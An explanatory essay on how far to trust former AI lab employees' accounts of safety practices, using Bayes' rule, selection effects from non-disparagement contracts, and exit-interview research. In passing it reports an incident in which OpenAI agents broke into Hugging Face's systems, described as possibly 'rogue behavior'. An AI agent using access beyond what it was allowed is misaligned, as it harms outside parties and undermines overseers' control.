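# How far to trust former AI lab staff's accounts of safety practices

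## What former staff say about AI labs, and how an account counts as evidence

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021) makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Since 2024, many people have left these companies and publicly described how their former employers handle safety, meaning the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. The companies often dispute these descriptions. A *post-departure account* is what a person says about a former employer's conduct after resigning or being dismissed. How much should such an account change the views of an outsider, such as a forecaster estimating the risk of an accident or an official deciding whether to regulate?

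The first large wave of departures came at OpenAI in 2024. In May, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team, but Leike said the team had been struggling to get computing power. Lawfare recounts that OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders had left. By August, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, was saying that resignations had gutted the group working on catastrophic risk. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

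In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies had a lot of information about the risks of their systems, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk. OpenAI's use of such agreements in its exit contracts had just become a scandal. They also asked the companies to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and outside experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail.

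A smaller cluster followed in February 2026, when at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week (Tech Brew, 2026). The second big wave came in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on October 3, days after the company dismissed three safety researchers.

Outsiders pay attention to former staff because there are few other sources on internal safety work. Most of what outsiders know comes from what the companies choose to publish, chiefly the safety reports that accompany a new model. These reports list the dangerous abilities that staff tested for and what they found, but they don't show which tests staff skipped, how many days they had for testing, or who argued against the launch.

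An insider's account usually mixes four kinds of statement. An *observation claim* states that a particular event happened or a particular rule existed, so records could confirm or refute it. Leike's remark about computing power is one, since OpenAI's allocation records would show what the team received. His remark about shiny products is a *judgement claim*, an evaluation of events that a colleague who saw the same events might not share. A *motive claim* gives the reason someone left, lost a job or made a decision. A *forecast* states what will happen, and an insider may get it wrong even while reporting the past correctly.

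### Robinson's essay, claim by claim

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he was responsible for much of what outsiders could read about the company's models.

Robinson's main complaint is about what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, its practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its guardrails afterwards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and pointed to the case in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thinks AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that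 one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) prints long passages of his essay and a reply from Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson. The table sorts the main claims on both sides.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robinson: a monitoring system raised an alarm, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later | Observation | Timestamps in the monitoring and training logs |
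| Robinson: he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe | Observation | Staff CVs, for the wider question of whether OpenAI employed such people |
| Robinson: the company's "culture is broken" and it takes too little care | Judgement | Nothing, until both sides accept a standard; after that, audits, near-miss records and anonymous staff surveys |
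| Robinson: he alone decided to speak out, though he has hired a PR firm | Motive | Messages and contracts from before the resignation |
| Robinson: failures will keep coming, and on a larger scale as systems grow more capable | Forecast | A count of later incidents, graded by severity under a fixed reporting rule |
| OpenAI: it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down | Observation | Dated decisions to stop, with the reasons staff wrote down at the time |
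| OpenAI: it is making sure that models don't outgrow its ability to manage and secure them | Judgement and forecast | Outside tests against thresholds that the company fixed in advance |

The claim about the alarm is the easiest to check, because OpenAI either has logs showing that gap or it doesn't. The exact wording also matters most for this claim. Saying that the run went on for two and a half hours after the alarm is a different accusation from saying that nobody looked at the alarm for that long, since staff might have spent the time working out whether it was false. The detail comes from 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese retelling of the essay, and each retelling can introduce errors.

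Robinson's remark about his colleagues covers only people he had met, so it would still be true if OpenAI employed a dozen former reactor engineers in its data centres. But someone who supervised 12 safety reports would probably have met a reactor engineer who worked on launch safety. Favourable accounts have the same limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent two years at OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he never found a smoke-filled room where people laughed at those who take safety seriously. He added that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety. Both men report that they did not see something, and the weight of each report depends on how likely he was to see it if it was there.

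The claim that "culture is broken" is harder to check, but Robinson supplies a yardstick that makes part of it testable. Records could show how many separate safeguards had to fail before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and whether one person's mistake could have been enough. People who know OpenAI well still disagree about the overall judgement. 新智元 reports that Joshua Achiam, who worked there for almost nine years and left in July, endorsed the core criticism and said that practices which worked a year earlier no longer prevent serious accidents. The pseudonymous commentator roon called iterative deployment a huge success. The two may agree about what happened, since Achiam is asking whether the method still works for the newest systems, while roon seems to be looking at its whole record.

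Part of the forecast follows logically, since a company that finds some of its problems after release will, by design, have some problems after release. Whether the failures are growing is an empirical question. A raw count would mislead, because a company that searches its records harder will find more incidents even if its agents behave no worse than before. This is why the table includes a fixed reporting rule.

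As for motive, 新智元 notes that Robinson was still advertising for a "safety transparency editor" on September 10, less than a month before he went public. He may have decided suddenly, but he may just as easily have been doing his job while he made up his mind.

In the statement, Pusateri disputes none of the events Robinson described but makes other claims, one of which had support that week. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A cancelled launch costs money, so it is better evidence than a sentence from a spokesperson. But it doesn't contradict Robinson, because his essay and the cancellation are both what we would expect from a company that rushes from launch to launch and catches some bad models at the last moment.

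### Coxon's resignation

Coxon's statement, seven paragraphs posted on X on September 8, was much shorter and has fewer claims that anyone could check. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

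Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, makes clear that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. This is a judgement claim and needs an agreed standard, just as Robinson's does. The word "racing" is partly an observation claim, which internal roadmaps, budgets and launch schedules could test. Coxon also said that his colleagues see the dangers and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. This is a motive claim about hundreds of other people, and an anonymous staff survey would be far better evidence for it than one researcher's impression. "Gambling with our lives" implies a forecast about catastrophe, and the best tests available before one happens are indirect, such as whether safeguards hold up as models improve. Coxon's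 last point was that private companies should not make such decisions alone. No record could settle that, because it concerns who ought to have authority.

In an unusual reply from inside Anthropic, Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science there, which is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

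Hubinger's post is strong evidence that there is no plan, because this is close to something he could observe, he is about as well placed as anyone to know, and the admission doesn't help his employer. It is much weaker evidence for the 10 percent figure, which is a personal forecast. Two researchers from the same small field, who have read the same papers and worked with similar models, may agree about the future because they share an assumption. Their agreement shows that the fear inside the company is real, but it is weaker evidence that the fear is correct.

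### Base rates, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

There is a standard way to say how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, and it needs two numbers.

The first is the *base rate*, which is how often something is true in comparable cases, before anyone looks at the details of this one. If investigators had checked 100 complaints of a certain type and found 20 correct, the base rate would be 20 percent. The odds of correct to incorrect would be 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

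The second is the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence would turn up equally often either way, and it should change nobody's mind. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins the two numbers:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Here is an example with invented figures, for a claim that a company let a training run continue for hours after an alarm:

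If the prior odds that a claim is true are 1 to 4, and a departing insider would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, then the report is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times as likely if the claim is true. The posterior odds are 1/4 × 6 = 6/4, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%.

So one account raised the probability of the claim from 20 percent to 60 percent. If the base rate had been low enough, the claim would still have been improbable after the same account.

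People tend to skip the bottom half of the ratio. OpenAI has thousands of employees, and in any company that size someone will eventually leave unhappy and say something like "the culture is broken", whether or not the safety work is poor. Those words alone therefore have a ratio not far above 1. Robinson's version deserves more weight because few people held his job and because he gives details. False claims about a specific alarm and delay should be rarer, since an insider who invented one would know that the company holds the logs and could publish them.

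Each claim in an account needs its own likelihood ratio, and a well-supported claim about an alarm should not raise confidence in an unsupported forecast. An insider who repeats events the public already knew about adds no evidence that they happened. Anyone who had read about the Hugging Face breach in the summer, for example, had already taken it into account by October.

### Sincerity, accuracy and importance

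Arguments about people who leave AI companies tend to become arguments about character. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that after Robinson's essay appeared, some users on X proposed that everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. The demand is reasonable up to a point, since a person who has already made a fortune risks less by speaking, which makes speaking weaker proof of conviction. But knowing that someone sincerely believes their account doesn't establish that the events in it happened.

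Sincere people can still get things wrong. In *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, published in Talking Points Memo, the journalist Josh Marshall was inclined to trust Robinson, who by his own account joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical both of AI boosters and of those who predict doom, and who is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. But Marshall suspected that people who spend three years in a place pick up many of its assumptions, and he thought he heard some of them in the way Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". The worry is fair, because "the agent went rogue" and "the agent followed a badly written instruction, using access that someone had left open" can describe the same log file, and an honest witness may offer the first without noticing that it is an interpretation.

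A claim's importance is how much would follow if it were true. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. Anyone can confirm that the advertising exists, and there is no obvious reason to doubt that she meant what she wrote, but her resignation should barely change a forecast about dangerous accidents. Coxon's warning would matter enormously if true, but it is very hard to check. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that his post drew 104 million views, which measures how much people cared and is no evidence about the risk. The size of the possible harm belongs in the decision about what to do. An official who also raises the probability because the claim is frightening counts that harm twice.

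## Who leaves, who speaks and who stays silent

The value of an account depends partly on who else could have spoken but didn't. An insider's story reaches the public only if a company hired the person, the person left, no contract or worry kept them quiet, they wanted to talk, and a reporter or a large online audience paid attention. People drop out at every step, and not at random, so the accounts outsiders hear are a biased sample of what insiders know. This distortion is called a *selection effect*.

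Few people who think that building advanced AI is reckless apply for jobs building it, but safety teams recruit from a small field in which many people feared a catastrophe long before they joined a lab. Kokotajlo had spent years forecasting rapid AI progress before he joined OpenAI in 2022. When someone like him leaves and warns of grave danger, the warning partly reflects views he held before he joined. His loss of confidence in the company while he worked there is more informative.

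*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes a larger change of mind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google DeepMind in 2023 knowing nothing about Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon have with Israel. She resigned in October 2026 over Nimbus and a newer contract with the Pentagon. Both contracts were already public, and her new first-hand claims are about dissent inside the company. She says a senior manager refused to let her team discuss Nimbus at a meeting, and that links she posted in internal channels disappeared if they contained the word "genocide".

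More than 600 Google employees, Liguori among them, petitioned the chief executive against the Pentagon deal. Counting only resignations would miss most of that opposition. Some people stay because they are content, and others because they hope to do more from the inside, as Liguori did for a while.

Sometimes the company decides who leaves. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. OpenAI said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree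 openly about safety. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to speaking out. The fear is hard to test from outside because the main sign would be people staying silent. Nolan (2026) concluded more broadly in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

Start-up employees usually take much of their pay as equity, or part-ownership of the company. Equity *vests* once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and people then tend to think of it as theirs. At OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars.

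*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed what OpenAI asked of departing staff. Vox published it on May 17, 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. The exit agreement, which Piper had seen, included a *non-disparagement agreement* that barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. It also barred them from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

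Such agreements are common. Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023) covered them a year earlier as a routine part of severance packages, so using one is poor evidence that a company has something to hide. But a laid-off worker normally gets extra money for signing and can turn it down, whereas OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. The secrecy clause was just as unusual, and it probably did more to mislead outsiders, because it stopped leavers from saying that they had signed something and couldn't comment, which would at least have warned people not to take their silence for approval.

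On May 22, Vox published a second article, based on leaked documents, about how OpenAI pressured departing staff to sign a release. OpenAI told them by letter that they had to sign within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In at least two cases, the papers expired after seven days. When one person asked for another week to read them, a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within seven days. Another was told that not signing "could impact your equity". One man declined and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then said he would keep his shares but threatened to exclude him from future sales. The shares did not trade on a stock market, so staff could sell them only at events the company arranged.

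Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on May 18, between the two articles. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". OpenAI may well never have taken back vested equity, but it would not have needed to if the threat was enough to keep former staff quiet.

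The second part is an observation claim about Altman's own knowledge, and the leaked documents bear on it. Business Insider reported that he had signed incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the company that held staff equity. The papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel a former employee's shares or block their sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who had signed the letter with the 60-day rule, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Gizmodo took the papers to suggest that Altman did know. He may have, but chief executives sign many long documents written by lawyers, and he may not have read or remembered a particular clause. His signature does show that he was given the terms and had a year to find out what he had signed.

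OpenAI reversed the policy on May 23. In a statement that Quartz quoted, the company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual agreement also binds the company not to criticise the employee. A junior engineer is unlikely to win such terms, so the exception probably left the most senior leavers still bound by their agreements. The Vox reporter believed that Sutskever was one of them.

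The wording of the releases also varied. Some former employees were told that OpenAI was releasing them from the agreement, others that it did "not intend to enforce" it, which is only a statement of intent. At least one former employee pointed out that the original contract could be changed only by a document both parties had signed. Still, some former employees began to speak out. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve of them asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Their brief accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. They might have filed it under the old terms too, but at much greater risk.

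### The canary list

The releases left some people free to criticise OpenAI but, as far as they could tell, still not free to mention the agreement they had been released from. One man who had worked there in 2017 wrote to the human resources department asking whether he could say that he had once been under such an agreement. He got permission, but he thought that others might be keeping quiet for the same reason.

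At the end of May 2024, two members of an online forum tried to work out which former OpenAI staff were free to speak. They compiled a list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed agreements limiting what they could say. They took their method from internet companies that expect secret government demands for customer data. Such a company posts a notice, called a "canary", saying it has never received a demand, and removes it if a demand arrives. Customers can then infer that there was a demand without the company disclosing it. Similarly, a former OpenAI employee who was free to speak could post a statement saying so, and each new statement would make the silence of the others a little more suspicious.

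Early on, only five people had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. A few more, including Hubinger, were free because they had never signed or OpenAI had never asked them to. The compilers worried most about at least twelve former employees who had moved into AI policy and six who had moved into safety evaluation, since the public would rely on them to judge OpenAI. Some of the worry was misplaced, as Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, reported that he had never signed, and Beth Barnes, who led METR, reported that OpenAI had released her.

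The Vox reporter thought that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees had told her so, nobody had told her otherwise, and she wasn't surprised that most people didn't announce it. If she was right, hundreds of people were free to speak but hadn't posted, so a missing canary was poor evidence that someone couldn't talk. A canary on the list was good evidence that a person could talk, but neither its presence nor its absence showed whether they had seen anything worth reporting.

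### What the other companies ask staff to sign

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the company's behalf in 2024 that it had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing these terms since June 1 of that year, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so. He did not claim that Anthropic had never used confidential non-disparagement terms.

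Google kept its terms for longer. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that some of Google DeepMind's London staff had contracts that barred them from criticising the company even after leaving. Google had changed the terms for new hires and said it did not enforce the old ones against former employees. According to Breese, an executive promised British staff in the first week of November 2026 that the company would not use the clause against leavers who criticised it. By then, Liguori had been speaking publicly for weeks at her own risk.

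The employees wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts, and they had a point. A later executive can withdraw a promise not to enforce a contract, and someone deciding in 2030 whether to publish a criticism would have to guess whether the promise still held. Two current employees who discussed the clause with *The Washington Post* stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

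Google DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that these kept some former staff out of the industry for up to a year, especially people from key projects. A researcher waiting out the year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though a non-compete doesn't forbid them to talk. By the end of the year, much of what they know about current models will be out of date.

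All these changes concern criticism; confidentiality agreements are separate. Barnes, who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions because she had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought there were stronger reasons to stay silent: confidentiality terms cover anything a person learned at the lab, a lab can become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, and many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

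Confidentiality terms also affect what former staff say when they do speak. Someone bound by both non-disparagement and confidentiality terms can't call the safety culture broken. Once the company lifts the non-disparagement terms, they can, but they still can't describe the meeting that convinced them unless whistleblower law protects them. Former staff can therefore give their judgements more safely than they can report what they saw, and outsiders complain that their accounts are vague. This vagueness should count against them somewhat less than it would against a witness who was free to give details.

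### How silencing changes the accounts that remain

An invented example shows when a gag distorts what outsiders hear. Suppose that 100 people leave a company, 20 of whom saw a safety lapse. Everyone is free to speak. Five of the 20 publicly criticise the company, as do 2 of the other 80, who misunderstood something or repeated a rumour. Outsiders hear seven critical accounts, of which five are sound. A leaver who saw a lapse is ten times as likely to speak out critically (5/20, or 25 percent) as one who didn't (2/80, or 2.5 percent).

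Now suppose the company makes departing staff sign a contract that can stop them from speaking. The table shows the example under three versions of the contract. The fractions are averages in the row where the contract silences half of each group.

| Contract | Critics who saw a lapse | Critics who did not | Share of critical accounts that are sound | Share of silent leavers who saw a lapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
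| None | 5 | 2 | 5 in 7 (71%) | 15 of 93 (16.1%) |
| Silences half of each group | 2.5 | 1 | 5 in 7 (71%) | 17.5 of 96.5 (18.1%) |
| Silences only the best informed | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 (33%) | 19 of 97 (19.6%) |
| Silences everyone | 0 | 0 | No accounts | 20 of 100 (20%) |

If the contract silences both groups equally, outsiders hear fewer accounts, but each one deserves as much trust as before. If it silences only the best informed, so that one of them speaks instead of five, the share of sound accounts falls from five in seven to one in three. The company can then truthfully say that most of the public criticism is wrong. An outsider can't tell these cases apart by counting critics, because the number falls from seven to three or four either way.

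The last column shows why silence under contract is little evidence either way. An outsider would start with a 20 percent estimate that a particular leaver had seen a lapse. If the leaver has no contract, their silence is mildly reassuring and lowers the estimate to about 16 percent. If a contract silences everyone, the estimate stays at 20 percent, because people who saw a lapse and people who didn't are equally quiet. Praise is also weak evidence when a contract forbids criticism. When Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than people) that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have meant it, but someone with mixed feelings and a non-disparagement agreement could have published the same sentence.

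There are good reasons to think OpenAI's terms silenced the best-informed staff more than others. People who stayed longer had more vested equity to lose and had usually seen more, and the exception for mutual agreements mainly affected senior staff. But a heavy penalty might mostly deter weak complaints, because someone who saw a serious lapse has a stronger reason to accept a loss than someone with a vague grievance. In the example, if the threat silenced both of the mistaken critics and two of the five sound ones, all three remaining accounts would be right. Nobody has the data to say which effect was larger at OpenAI. I would guess that the terms mostly silenced the best informed, because most people never risk millions of dollars for any reason.

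### What Kokotajlo gave up

Kokotajlo was one of the few who took that risk. He left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign, and Piper reported that he had to give up what would probably have become a huge sum. He told *The New York Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI reversed its policy a few weeks later, so he stood to keep the equity after all. But he didn't know that when he refused to sign, so his refusal still shows that he was willing to lose it.

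The choice is strong evidence that he was sincere. Hardly anyone would give up most of their savings for the right to voice a concern they didn't have. Someone who wanted only attention and the respect of like-minded people could have found a cheaper way to get them.

It is much weaker evidence that he was right. An employee who saw a real lapse and one who honestly misread a harmless event would both believe that the public is in danger. Both may be equally willing to make the sacrifice, so it can't help an outsider tell them apart. In Bayesian terms, the sacrifice has a high likelihood ratio for sincerity, but among sincere people its ratio for accuracy is close to 1.

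If a former employee was willing to give up money to speak freely, they are less likely to be lying. This matters most for claims about what they witnessed, such as "I was in the room when the manager cancelled the test", because lying is the main worry there. It adds little support to a prediction that a company will behave irresponsibly when it builds AGI, since the main worry is that the person is mistaken. Kokotajlo also gave up money to be free to speak in general, not to back any one statement, so his later claim about the testing of GPT-4 in India needs its own evidence.

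### Favourable, mixed and changing accounts

Some former staff speak favorably of the lab they left. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published a long and mostly positive account in July 2025, soon after leaving. He wrote that OpenAI did more safety work than its online critics supposed, and that many people worked on it. OpenAI had dropped its old exit terms by then, so his praise is stronger evidence than the same praise would have been in 2023.

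French-Owen had been at OpenAI for about a year and had worked on a product. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with bioweapons, than to AI systems that seek power or rapidly improve themselves. He also thought that OpenAI should publish more of its safety work. His account fits what Leike and Kokotajlo had said about neglect of the more distant dangers, and it carries some extra weight because he liked the company. But a product engineer would encounter work on practical risks far more often than work on distant ones, whatever the company's priorities were.

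Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and warned that the technology could become dangerous. *The New York Times* broke the story, and Hinton objected the same day to its implication that he had left to criticise Google. He said that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had "acted very responsibly". He does not belong among the people who quit over a lab's safety practices, because he warned about the technology but approved of his employer's conduct.

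Accounts can also change after the first statement. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, but added that the company's leaders would not dispute this, and said he was leaving mainly to publish freely and work independently. His criticism was much sharper in March 2025, after OpenAI published a description of its safety philosophy in which it presented its cautious release of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as a product of older thinking. Brundage, who had worked on that release, accused the company of rewriting history and of treating concerns as alarmist unless someone could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

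The new document gave him something new to criticise, so the change doesn't prove that he had been holding back in October. Even so, anyone who had classed him as having left on good terms would have needed to reconsider within five months. His complaint about GPT-2 is also easier to check than most, because OpenAI publicly explained its reasons for the staged release at the time.

### Whom the press reports

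Reporters choose which of the former staff who speak out to cover, and a warning makes a better story than a contented farewell. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described the departures of February 2026 as researchers walking away from building guardrails. Other outlets focus on different leavers. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasted Liguori, who objected to what Google was doing now, with researchers who had quit because they feared that AI might someday turn against humanity. Depending on the outlet, a reader could conclude that insiders mostly fear extinction or that they mostly object to military work.

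Some former staff publish their own accounts. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes at length his attempts to stop the Pentagon deal, including a lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A news story would probably have cut most of this detail. It helps a careful reader because Dean and the others Turner names can contradict him if he misreports their conversations. Self-publication doesn't remove the selection effect, though, because people with strong complaints are still the most likely to write at length. Hundreds of others have left the same companies without publishing anything, and human resources staff may be the only people who asked them why they left.

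## What exit interviews show about stated reasons for leaving

Many companies ask departing staff why they are leaving in an *exit interview*, a conversation with a company representative in the last days of the job. It usually also covers the boss, the pay and the working conditions. For about a century, researchers have doubted the reasons people give in these interviews. *Employment Psychology*, an early handbook, called the data from casual interviews "worse than useless".

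The setting of an exit interview doesn't encourage frankness. König, Richter and Isak, in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*, surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job, 67 of whom had had an exit interview. The direct supervisor conducted four out of five of those interviews, so in those cases an employee leaving because of a bad supervisor would have had to say so to that supervisor. Human resources staff seem less worried about this than researchers are. Johns, in *Human Resource Practitioners’ Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, surveyed 57 of them in Australia, and about 90 percent thought that leavers answered honestly.

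### How researchers check the answers

The simplest way to check the reasons people give in exit interviews is to ask them again after they have left. Lefkowitz and Katz did this in 1969, and König and colleagues report that the reasons in the interviews only weakly matched those in the later questionnaires. In the interviews, people held back opinions and gave more socially acceptable reasons. In a 1985 study by Zarandona and Camuso, leavers' reasons shifted from pay towards supervision when they were asked again about 18 months later. Feinberg and Jeppesen (2000) also found distorted answers in retailing, and thought a company that reorganised itself around exit interviews might do more harm than good.

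Another check is to change the interviewer. In the 1970s, Hinrichs compared three sources on why professional employees had resigned: interviews by the company's managers, interviews by an outside consultant, and a questionnaire the company posted to them afterwards. *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) reports that over three successive years the managers' results did not correlate significantly with the questionnaire's. That doesn't prove the two were unrelated, but a company that ranked its problems from the managers' notes could easily have worked on the wrong ones.

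Both checks rely on leavers, which is a problem even if every leaver is honest. Suppose that 60 percent of the nurses who resign from a hospital complain about night shifts, and so do 60 percent of those who stay. The leavers' complaints then don't show that night shifts caused the resignations. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) checked exit interviews against a one-year panel study of the same hospital's nurses. The panel study included data from before anyone resigned and compared leavers with stayers. Causal conclusions drawn from the exit interviews alone turned out to be "overly simplistic and misleading" for managers.

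Comparing leavers with stayers also helps in judging why people leave AI labs. Coxon left Anthropic, but Hubinger, who shares his fear, still worked there when he endorsed the warning. Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, but most of the colleagues who joined her in signing the petition against the Pentagon deal did not. Fear and moral objection may have been necessary for these resignations, but they can't be the whole explanation, because many people who shared them stayed. Savings, another job offer, a quarrel with a manager or a different view of how much good one can do from inside a lab could have made the difference.

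### Three versions of the same departures

For *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover* (1991), Campion collected three versions of why people had left a university in 1987. The first was a form in the personnel file, on which the supervisor had to choose a single reason. For the other two, Campion sent questionnaires to the supervisors and the former employees 3 to 15 months after the departures and let them give several reasons. All three versions existed for 278 departures. The table shows some of the reasons as a percentage of all the reasons in each source.

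| Reason | Personnel file | Supervisor, later | Former employee, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher wages or career opportunity | 30.7 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Personal factors | 11.3 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Health | 3.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.5 |

The 278 former employees gave 464 reasons, so 9.5 percent means about 44 people blamed their supervisor. That reason appeared in one of the 278 files. The supervisor filled in the form and had to add a written explanation for awkward reasons such as this one, which makes the gap less surprising. The files still had some value, since in 71 percent of cases the reason in the file was among those the former employee gave later. But the full lists matched in only 37 percent, partly because the form had room for just one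 reason.

The later answers may have been truer, or people may have changed their stories in the meantime. Campion says the study cannot determine whether the extra reasons were already there at the time. The supervisors' answers in the middle column help a little. Supervisors also mentioned health and working conditions far more often in the later questionnaire than on the form, and they mentioned health at nearly the same rate as the former employees. It's hard to see why a supervisor would invent bad working conditions months afterwards, so the forms were probably wrong on these two points.

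Complaints about supervision have no such support, because only the former employees' answers changed. They may have kept quiet to leave on good terms, and their supervisors never knew about the problem or wouldn't admit it. Some may have decided only afterwards that the boss had been the problem all along, which is easy to do when looking back. Both probably happened, but the data don't show in what proportion.

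Surveying people before they leave reduces memory errors, but they may still not be candid. Tellez (2014), in *Testing the Unfolding Theory of Turnover*, points out that some earlier researchers had questioned people three to five years after they quit. She surveyed 107 people at a Silicon Valley software company in their last weeks there, when they still had colleagues and references to think about. A better check is to look at what people did next. If someone who left "for family reasons" is working full-time elsewhere a year later, the stated reason looks doubtful. It may still be true, though. A parent might leave a job with constant travel for one without it, in which case family and working conditions are both true reasons.

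### Why people leave things out

Johns, in *The Effectiveness of Exit Interviews in Reducing Employee Turnover*, followed ten editorial staff who were leaving a publisher in Sydney. One hoped for a reference from his manager and wasn't going to say anything to endanger it. Another thought she might want to come back. All ten worried about what their comments could do to the colleagues who stayed. Even so, seven considered the interview a good way to voice complaints, so people who censor themselves may still feel they have been frank.

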